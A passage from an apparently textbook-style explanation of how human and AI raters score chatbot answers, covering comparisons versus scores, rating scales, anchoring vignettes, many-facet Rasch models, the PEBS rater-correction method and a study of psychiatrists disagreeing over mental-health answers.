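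The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose one answer scores 9 out of 10 for completeness and 4 for polish, while another scores 5 and 8. A rater who sees them separately can't easily tell what is missing, so polish might make up 80% of the judgement. The first answer then gets 5.0 overall and the second 7.4. If completeness rises to 60% of the judgement when the answers appear together, the first gets 7.0 and the second 6.2. The earlier scoring rule assumed that a rater perceives the same quality, q, in both formats. Here q changes with the format, so the difference between the separate scores doesn't predict which answer the rater will prefer when comparing them.

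Experiments with gambles also suggest that seeing both options matters more than the kind of answer people give. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who saw gambles separately favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or setting prices. Showing the gambles together shifted preferences towards the safer ones.

Flaws can also count for more when people judge something alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a long answer with many good points and two mistakes may score lower than a shorter answer with no mistakes when each is rated alone.

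Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, explain such results by suggesting that people average the parts of something they judge alone but add them up when they compare. If so, mildly useful padding would lower an answer's score but help it win comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' data don't show this. The answers people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and scores didn't rise or fall steadily with length. But this was a weak test because Alpaca's answers were all short.

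### What comparisons remove, keep and lose

Developers often choose comparisons because they cancel out a rater's consistent harshness or leniency. Comparisons also make small differences easier to see and sometimes expose a mistake. If one answer gives a date as 1912 and the other as 1921, the rater knows that at least one is wrong.

Comparisons don't correct a different reading of the task. The person who found the orange question boring was judging entertainment value, which the guidelines never mentioned. Changing from scores to comparisons may even introduce a different reading, if raters attend to other qualities when they see two answers. The side-by-side preference isn't necessarily the right one either. *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* argues that neither way of judging is reliable, partly because people who compare options may give too much weight to features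 that hardly affect their experience. For example, a slightly warmer greeting might decide a comparison, although a user who saw only the other answer would never miss it.

Comparisons also don't show whether either answer is good enough. Both answers to the peeling instruction failed, yet the story won and would receive a higher reward than the short question. Ties don't show this either, because the same button covered "equally good" and "equally bad". Training the reward model on comparisons also left out all ties, which made up 47% of GPT-3.5's choices.

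A designer can recover some of this information by also asking whether the preferred answer is acceptable. Raters answer that question by their own standards, so their severity affects the acceptability judgment but not the comparison.

### Does the numerical scale matter?

Designers who use scores have to choose a range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, covering tasks from spotting toxic language to judging chatbot answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the endpoints rather than the number of available steps.

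The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently scores higher than another.

| Scale | Agreement among humans | Agreement among models | Agreement between the human and model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
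| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The scale made little difference to agreement among humans, but those figures appear to be for the average of all 12 people's ratings. If so, a single person's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three scales. This matters because designers often have only one to three raters per item.

Li, Zhao and colleagues favour the 0–5 scale because human and model averages agreed best on it. Its advantage over 0–100 is too small to mean much with 150 items. The 0–10 scale did worse than both, and it is hard to see why, since it lies between them. On the items closest to ordinary chatbot use, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100, but there were only 25 such items.

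The models' scores also changed more between scales for chatbot answers than for moral choices. After the researchers converted all scores to the same range, a model's scores on the three scales agreed at 0.96 on average for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. A developer who changes the scale halfway through a project can't safely convert the old scores by multiplication, at least when a model is the judge.

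### Putting comparisons from different prompts on one scale

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model fitted to those comparisons learns only the differences in reward between such answers. It can rank the answers to each prompt, but its scores don't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. This does little harm in training a policy, which only has to choose among answers to a given prompt. It matters when developers want to find the prompts their model handles badly, or to discard every answer below some standard.

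Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) address this problem for search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. The prompt is a search query and the items are documents, which a language model judges in two ways. It assesses them in groups of ten, which yields comparisons and a ranking for each query. It also answers five yes/no questions about each document, such as whether its topic is related to the query, whether it answers the query directly, and whether it covers the topic in depth.

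The yes/no questions are the same for every query, so they can link the rankings. The researchers use item response theory, the method that estimates exam difficulty from students' results. The documents take the place of students, and the five criteria are the exam:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

Here θ is the document's score from comparisons within its query, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ is how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. For each query, α moves all the scores up or down and τ stretches or compresses them. The algorithm fits α and τ to the yes/no answers. Since τ is positive, the order of documents within a query never changes.

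After this adjustment, τθ + α means the same for every query. A document at 2 has about an 82% chance of passing the "direct answer" criterion, and one at −1 has about a 12% chance. Multiplying by τ matters as well as adding α, because τ varied about threefold between queries. The same gap in comparison scores could therefore represent a small difference in relevance for one query and a large one for another.

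Human judgements served only as a check on the model's scores. Forty-six paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing those scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, which is good evidence that the yes/no questions put the queries on a more comparable scale. But the annotators answered questions that resembled the model's criteria, so the test couldn't show whether those criteria were the right ones. Schmidt and colleagues note that their scores measure perceived relevance, not factual correctness. They worked at Cohere, which sells two of the 14 ranking systems they tested.

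They suggest using the same method for chatbot comparisons but haven't tested it there. The criteria would have to mean the same thing for every prompt, which is harder when one user wants a poem and another wants a tax calculation. Human raters, rather than a model, could answer the yes/no questions, but differences in how strict they are would distort the adjustment unless several raters worked on each prompt or the formula included a term for the rater.

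## Correcting scores for each rater's severity and scale use

Designers can also let raters use a scale in their own way and adjust the scores afterwards. These differences between raters can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a project on aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, and another to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, but some never declared a tie and others declared one in up to a quarter of pairs.

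Comparisons don't show whether an answer is good enough, so many projects still need scores. Several methods can put different raters' scores on a common scale. They all rely on information about how each rater scores, such as their scores on items that other raters have also judged.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, people in the Indian state of Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report the least. Researchers who took these answers literally would conclude that Bihar was healthier. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, points out that medical tests can provide an outside standard for checking reports about health. There is no such test for political influence or the quality of a chatbot's advice.

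*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed asking survey respondents to rate a few imaginary people as well as themselves. Everyone reads the same short descriptions of these people, called anchoring vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate them show differences in how they use the scale.

One set of vignettes concerned political influence. Alison lacks clean drinking water, but she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks likely to win. Jane has the same problem and thinks voting for the opposition would be futile. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rated how much say each person had in getting the government to address their concerns, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and answered the same question about themselves.

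King and colleagues tried this on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents claimed more influence than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses. The researchers had no independent measure of influence, but the corrected result fits what is known about the two political systems much better than the raw answers do.

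Designers could do the same with chatbot answers. Suppose every rater scores three reference answers that the designers consider weak, middling and good. A lenient rater then scores a new answer, X, and a strict rater scores another, Y.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference answer | 50 | 20 |
| Middling reference answer | 70 | 40 |
| Good reference answer | 95 | 65 |
| Answer X | 65 | – |
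| Answer Y | – | 55 |

X has the higher score, but Y is better because the lenient rater put X below the middling reference answer and the strict rater put Y above it. The method turns these positions into numbers from 1 to 7. An answer gets a 1 if it is below the weak reference, a 2 if it is equal to that reference, a 3 if it is between the weak and middling ones, and so on up to a 7 if it is above the good one. X gets a 3 and Y a 5.

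The scores in the table follow the rating formula from the opening section, s = 50 + a(q − r), with a spread of a = 1 and reference points of r = 30 and r = 60. The designers don't need to know these values or the exact quality of the reference answers. They need only the order of the reference answers, so the method works even if a rater's scores don't rise in a straight line with quality. But the result is coarse, because all answers between the middling and the good reference get a 5. An answer's position may also be uncertain if a rater gives two references the same score or puts them in the wrong order.

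The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for whatever the researchers want to measure. It would fail if people who feel inferior required more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate Alison that way. With chatbots, it would fail if raters recognised the reference answers as a test and scored them more carefully than other answers.

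Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of the property in each vignette, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought about influence through elections and others about influence through personal connections. It could fail for AI feedback too, since a confident reference answer with a factual mistake might seem weak to one rater and good to another. The designers would then be adjusting scores using an answer that represents different levels of quality to different raters.

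Health surveys give reason to doubt both assumptions when raters come from different countries. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both assumptions failed between countries, and vignette equivalence failed within some of them. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) also report in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* that surveys often violate the assumptions, and they tried replacing the text with pictures. Raters trained on the same guidelines may be more alike than the populations of eight countries, but designers with an international workforce should check whether the assumptions hold.

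### The many-facet Rasch model

Vignettes reveal a rater's scale use through a few shared items. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, can use all the ratings in a project. It extends the Rasch model, which estimates the difficulty of exam questions from students' results, by adding the severity of each rater. In its basic form,

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k, so the left side expresses how likely that score is compared with the one just below it. The right side has four terms:

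- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. For example, summaries may find it harder to get a high score for coverage than for clarity.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τ_k is a threshold, which sets how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and the threshold between scores 5 and 6 are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right side equals 2. The odds of a 6 over a 5 are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the rater picks the 6 in 88% of cases where the choice is between these two scores. A strict rater with a severity of 1 picks it in half of those cases. Software estimates all the terms by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable.

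Researchers can convert the results back to the original rating scale by calculating a "fair average", the score an output would be expected to get from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays by language learners.

Severity plays the same role here as r in the rating formula, because only the difference between quality and severity affects the score. The basic model has no equivalent of the spread, a, because all raters share the same thresholds, but extended versions give each rater their own. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, only an exceptional output gets a top score and most outputs get middle scores, a habit called centrality. If the thresholds are close together, small differences in quality move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

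Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied the basic model to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked ten questions about each comment, including whether it was hate speech, whether it was respectful, whether it was insulting and whether it called for genocide. The model combined the answers into one score on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Because a higher score means more hateful speech, a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful.

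The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the answers to the ten questions from a comment's text and the rater's severity. The severity input lets the network account for low ratings that are due to the rater rather than the comment. A designer could give a reward model the same information during training, then set severity to average when using the model. In this project the advantage was small. Scores calculated from the network's predictions correlated at 0.843 with the comments' corrected scores, compared with 0.839 for a network that predicted the corrected scores directly.

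### Why raters must overlap

Suppose lenient raters score only batch A and strict raters score only batch B. If batch B gets low scores, we can't tell from the data whether its outputs are poor or its raters are harsh. In the formula, adding 1 to the quality of every output in batch B and 1 to the severity of every rater who scored it leaves all the predictions unchanged. The software can therefore find many solutions that fit the scores equally well but differ on which batch is better.

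Even with several ratings per output, the designers can't separate severity from quality if the same three strict raters score everything in batch B and nothing else. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five ratings per output but stress that groups of raters must also share outputs. Not everyone has to score the same outputs. If Anna and Ben share some, and Ben and Carla share others, the designers can compare Anna with Carla through Ben, although each extra link adds uncertainty.

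Kennedy and colleagues built such links into their project. Each rater scored 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set and covered the range from supportive to extremely hateful, so they worked much like vignettes. The other 20 came in groups of four, and the researchers gave each group to four raters. This design connected all the raters in one network and ensured nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

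When raters don't score the same items, designers can sometimes rely on random assignment. If every rater gets a similar mix of items, designers can compare each score with that rater's other scores. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging edited images, converted each annotator's scores to percentiles before training a reward model. Suppose a lenient rater gives 40% of items a 4 and the rest a 5, while a strict rater gives 40% a 3 and the rest a 4. If each score is assigned the midpoint of its percentile range, the lenient rater's 4 and the strict rater's 3 both become the 20th percentile, and their higher scores both become the 70th.

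Percentiles correct both severity and spread without a complicated model, but only if the raters' batches are similar. If experts get all the difficult questions, and chatbots answer those badly, converting the experts' scores to percentiles will make the bad answers look as good as the answers other raters scored. The many-facet model can avoid this error as long as the experts also score answers to some ordinary questions.

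### OpenAI's summary scores, reanalysed

When OpenAI's labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for its 2020 project, the researchers compared systems by their average scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish took the published scores for news summaries and corrected them with a many-facet model that gave each rater their own thresholds. The data contain 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, covering 639 articles and 19 systems. (The systems include human writers and a simple program that copies an article's first three sentences.)

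At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries. The researchers measured agreement on these with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy.

These values are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s. If nearly everyone gives a 7 to nearly everything, two raters will often agree by chance, which leaves little room to agree more often than chance. When rating accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time and were within one point 77.4% of the time. The frequent 7s may mean that the summaries were good, or that the raters couldn't tell the top scores apart.

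Most raters had a severity close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict. Rater 10 was both strict and unusually likely to give middle scores, a tendency called centrality. Separate estimates of severity and centrality let the designers address both habits in further training, whereas an ordinary agreement figure would show only that this rater disagreed with the others.

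The correction changed the ranking of the systems. T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest average score. Another model trained on example news summaries came second, and the larger of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had raised some systems' scores and harsh raters had lowered others. Rater 10, for instance, had scored summaries by the model that came first after the correction.

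The new ranking is less secure than the old one's flaws might suggest, because part of the change had nothing to do with raters. When the researchers fitted a version of the statistical model without rater terms, the larger human-feedback model still moved up to second place.

A more serious problem is that they fitted the model separately for each system. A version that included all the systems couldn't be estimated. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so the software sets one for each fit, often at the average severity. Suppose system A's raters have true severities of 0 and 2, and system B's have −2 and 0. If each pair is centred separately, both appear to have severities of −1 and 1. Each fit then corrects for differences within its own pair, but the greater overall severity of A's raters still lowers A's scores. Comparing the systems requires a link between the separate scales.

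It is also unclear how unevenly the raters were distributed. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, which should hardly affect the ranking. But 6,312 ratings for 639 articles is only about ten per article, so many articles can't have had all 19 summaries scored. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. Directly comparing summaries from the top systems would be a good check, because a rater's severity would cancel out.

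### Language models on the human scale

The same model can place AI judges and people on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the hate speech data to do this for nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity.

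All nine models were less severe than the median human, which on this scale means they called comments hateful more readily. If a developer replaced human raters with any of the nine without a correction, the same comments would look more hateful in the data. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

Subtracting one severity value per model would fix only part of this. Compared with what their overall severity predicted, the language models were more likely to apply the label "hate speech" but generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. Their severity also depended on who the comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

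When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher answer over the next lower one fell by almost half. The effect on the other five models was not statistically significant.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on agreement. On the question about violence, the language models' agreement was 0.758, where 1 is perfect, but the thresholds were out of order. Thresholds should rise along the scale, so that "strongly agree" takes more hatefulness than "agree". When they don't, some answers aren't the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, and a five-point question works more like one with two or three answers. The designers of the original scale had found a similar problem in people's answers about genocide and reduced that question to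 two options.

Human severity isn't constant either. Raters at Bing, for example, scored pages more harshly in the early morning than in the afternoon. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common rater models for assuming that item order doesn't affect severity, because a rating may depend on what the rater judged before. A model with one severity per rater averages over such changes, so it will correct too little when the rater is harshest and too much when they are most lenient.

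### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

Developers who already have a reward model can use its predictions as the common standard. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, compares each rater's scores with the reward model's predictions for the same answers and fits a straight line for that rater:

score = α × prediction + β

The slope α shows how many points the rater's score moves when the prediction rises by one unit, and the offset β shows how high the rater's scores are in general. The rating formula has the same form once its terms are rearranged:

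s = 50 + a(q − r) = aq + (50 − ar)

The slope is the spread, a, and the offset is 50 − ar. In the opening section's example, where a = 1, the lenient rater (r = 40) has an offset of 10 and the strict rater (r = 70) has an offset of −20. PEBS differs in having no independent measure of the quality, q, and uses the reward model's prediction instead. If the reward model overrates long answers, a rater who doesn't will look inconsistent or severe.

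A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, since one unusual answer can tilt it. PEBS therefore moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters really differ (it has nothing to do with the thresholds in the Rasch model) and V measures the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. Suppose raters' offsets have a variance of 100, and a rater's individual scores vary around the line with a variance of 400. With five scores, V is roughly 400/5 = 80 and ω is 0.56. If this rater's offset appears to be 18 points above average, PEBS treats it as 10 points above. With 50 scores, V falls to 8, ω rises to 0.93, and PEBS uses about 17 of the 18 points.

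Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. He fitted the lines to some of each person's scores and predicted the rest. The table shows the root mean squared error for 1,394 raters, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
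| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for all raters. Most of this came from treating raters separately, and shrinkage added the last 0.4 percentage points. Adjusting only the offsets would have reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes by 0.7%. Adjusting the offsets helped even when the reward model's predictions carried no information about the answers. PEBS therefore mainly corrects for whether a person usually gives high or low scores, which is useful but simple. A typical error of 23 points remains.

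Raters' habits were fairly stable over time. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier scores and predicted later ones, the error still fell by 7.6%. PEBS began to help at five ratings per person, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse than a single line for everyone. It also increased the error for 28.1% of raters. People with unusual standards and few ratings are at particular risk, because shrinkage pulls their estimates strongly towards the average. Raj recommends checking whether these raters come from underrepresented groups.

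Designers can't replace these individual estimates with demographic information. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. King and colleagues developed a cheaper version of their method that gives the vignettes to only some respondents and predicts the others' scale use from their known characteristics. If raters elsewhere resemble those in PRISM, this version would lose most of the method's benefit, so every rater should score the reference answers.

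### Why the order of two answers did not change

On pairs of answers, the reward model picked the one that the rater preferred 68.3% of the time, both with one line for everyone and with PEBS. The two figures had to match. If the reward model predicts p_X for one answer and p_Y for the other, the difference between the two predicted scores for a given rater is

(αp_Y + β) − (αp_X + β) = α(p_Y − p_X)

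The offset cancels out, and a positive slope can't change the sign of the remaining difference. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.) For the same reason, the correction can't change which of many answers a reward model scores highest for a particular rater.

The slope does change how confident a prediction is, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a larger gap between two rewards means a more certain preference. PEBS produced a 5.7% improvement in the standard measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. A minority of raters accounted for that improvement, and there was almost none for the typical pair.

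A correction can change the order of two answers if different people scored them. In the opening example, the lenient rater gave X a 70 and the strict rater gave Y a 50. Subtracting the raters' offsets of 10 and −20 gives X a 60 and Y a 70, which correctly puts Y above X. Engineers benefit from this only if they correct the scores before training the reward model. The main PEBS tests left the reward model unchanged.

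Raj also reports relabelling preference pairs with the corrected rewards and training new models on them. Accuracy on people whose data the models had not seen rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. It is hard to credit the rater correction with this gain, because the corrected and uncorrected rewards favour the same answer if each pair comes from one rater. The gain may come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. Relabelling the pairs with the uncorrected reward model would show how much the correction contributes.

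Results with other data and other base models were mixed. PEBS reduced the error by 9.7% on a set of harmfulness ratings. On coherence scores from HelpSteer2, another public dataset, it reduced the error by 42% with one base model but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the reward models on verbosity instead of coherence, the coherence error fell with all four base models he tried. He suspects an interaction between the training target and the type of model, but most of these results come from a single training run. The HelpSteer2 analysis also grouped scores by prompt, not by rater, so the failures are stronger evidence about how safely the technique transfers than about raters. On PRISM itself, PEBS helped with all three reward models tested.

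*PEBS* is a single-author workshop paper, and no independent replication appears to exist. Its mathematics is standard, and a designer can easily check on held-out scores whether the method helps in a new project. This check is necessary because the failures were large.

### A harsh rater or a different standard

These methods assume that raters differ in how they use the scale but agree about what makes an output good. If a rater values something else, the correction can create an error. Suppose a long answer and a short answer both deserve a 60. Most raters give both that score, but one dislikes long answers and gives the long one a 40 and the short one a 60. This rater's average is 10 points below everyone else's, so a model with one severity per rater adds 10 points to both scores. The long answer then has a 50, still too low, and the short answer has a 70, now too high.

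The designers could notice this from the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions. The long answer scored 10 points below its prediction and the short one 10 above, and the same pattern would recur across the rater's work. But if the rater had seen only long answers, every score would be 20 points low, and the rater would look like a harsh judge with ordinary tastes.

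A more detailed model can include a separate term for how each rater treats long answers, just as Sachdeva and Boudol included terms for the groups that comments were about. This works only for features the designers thought to record. The designers must also decide whether a rater's dislike of long answers is a bias to remove or an opinion to respect, because the statistics are the same in both cases.

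Residuals can also come from carelessness, so designers can ask raters to score some items twice before fitting any correction. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than 30 points out of 100 as inconsistent. A severity estimate means little for a rater whose scores change that much.

Designers can use the disagreement that remains after the correction to find items that need discussion, but people and AI judges may disagree on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet model to scores from eight people and another to scores from 17 language models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the rank correlation between the sizes of the remaining disagreements about each aspect of each summary was only 0.09. Remaining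 disagreement was especially large among the language models on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and among people on whether it was coherent. A developer who sends people only the cases on which AI judges disagree will miss many of the cases on which people disagree.

An error that all raters share leaves no residual. If every rater scores confident answers 10 points too high, the model estimates that those answers are 10 points better than they are. The model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, and PEBS shrinks its estimates towards the raters' average, so both methods use the group as the standard.

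Reference answers can expose an error that raters share if the designers have independently established the quality of those answers. For example, the designers could include a confident answer they know is false and a hesitant one they know is correct. If nearly every rater prefers the false one, the problem isn't severity, and adjusting individual raters' scores won't correct it.

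## Psychiatrists rating mental health answers: when raters disagree about what is being measured

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate chatbot answers to people in distress, then interviewed them about how they had chosen their scores. The psychiatrists differed in more than how harshly they scored.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

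Psychiatrist A treats children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience. B treats adults and had 13 years, and C treats both and had eight. All three had trained in the United States.

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric and discussing practice ratings. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written an answer, and scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The rubric described each score in words.

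| Factor | Reliability of one rater (ICC) | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
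| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb. Averaging all three raters' scores raises the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on the factor.

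These figures overstate the disagreement on some factors. A and C gave identical scores a third of the time. The ICC depends on how much the answers differ, and four modern chatbots may have written answers of fairly similar quality. Adding a few deliberately terrible answers would probably have raised the ICC, even if the psychiatrists had scored the rest the same way.

Disagreement also varied with the kind of risk. The three scores were furthest from their mean for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts (0.60 points each), then self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56), and closest for answers about ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the researchers chose these two categories from opposite ends of a list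 of ten, and each had only 36 answers, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### A 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

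Krippendorff's alpha for this factor is negative, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring answers low when another scored them high. But alpha also turns negative when raters merely score at different levels, because it compares how much raters differ on the same answer with how much scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They differ on every answer, but two scores drawn at random differ only half the time, so alpha is about −1, even though neither rater ranked one answer above another. In the real data, the psychiatrists differed mainly in level. The ICC was slightly positive, so they had a weak tendency to put the answers in the same order.

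The interviews show that C and A judged boundaries by different criteria. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. It would therefore be a mistake for a designer to treat the difference in level as severity and remove it by adding 1.7 points to all of C's boundary scores. That would turn C's judgement that nearly every answer failed into a judgement that nearly every answer was good.

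C was not harsh in general either, since C gave the highest scores of the three on both harm factors. The printed rubric defines a 5 on these factors as no foreseeable harm, so if the psychiatrists followed it, C considered the answers safer than the other two did, but inadequate in other ways. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the same scores as a sign that C saw the most danger.

The researchers trace the disagreements to three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first and passed most answers that wouldn't hurt anyone, even if they did little to help. Rater B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot lacks information about how isolated users are or whom they can turn to, C wanted its answers to state its limits explicitly.

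These explanations fit the scores, but the psychiatrists were interviewed after rating and may have constructed a philosophy to justify what they did. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate outlook from personal habit. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study also can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was carelessness. The claim that the experts disagreed on principle is convincing for boundaries, where one of them followed an explicit rule, but less certain for the other factors.

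Some disagreement may also come from missing information. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive the answer, and that two raters may imagine different people. Judges who set exam pass marks have the same problem when they picture a borderline candidate. Designers can reduce this problem by describing the user's age, situation and access to care with each message.

### What an average would teach a model

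If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means a mildly over-directive answer with a partial disclaimer, which neither psychiatrist thinks is an accurate description of this answer.

Now suppose the chatbot adds an explicit reminder that it is an AI, and both psychiatrists give the new version a 4. The average rises from 3 to 4, so a reward model trained on averages learns that the reminder is worth one point, although it raised C's rating by two points and didn't change A's.

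The difference affects behaviour when the reminder also lowers the reward, for example by making the answer colder. If the colder tone lowers the total reward by half a point, the trained model will include the reminder, although A would leave it out. If it lowers the reward by 1.5 points, the model will leave the reminder out, although C would include it. A second rater who shares A's view would lower the reminder's value to 0.67 points, so a hiring decision could change how the chatbot speaks to people in crisis. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice. It sets how much warmth the model will give up for disclosure, and no clinician on the panel chose that amount.

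### Four kinds of answer

Before deciding how to combine such scores, designers need to know whether each one expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer, and each needs different treatment.

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Test | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (non-attitude) | The rater has to answer but has no view | Ask the same question again later | Leave it out or give it less weight |
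| Preference formed on the spot | The rater builds a judgement from whatever stands out | Ask for the same thing in different words | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Artefact of the question | The task, layout or careless reading produces the answer | Swap the order of the options; include obvious failures | Repair the task or screen raters |
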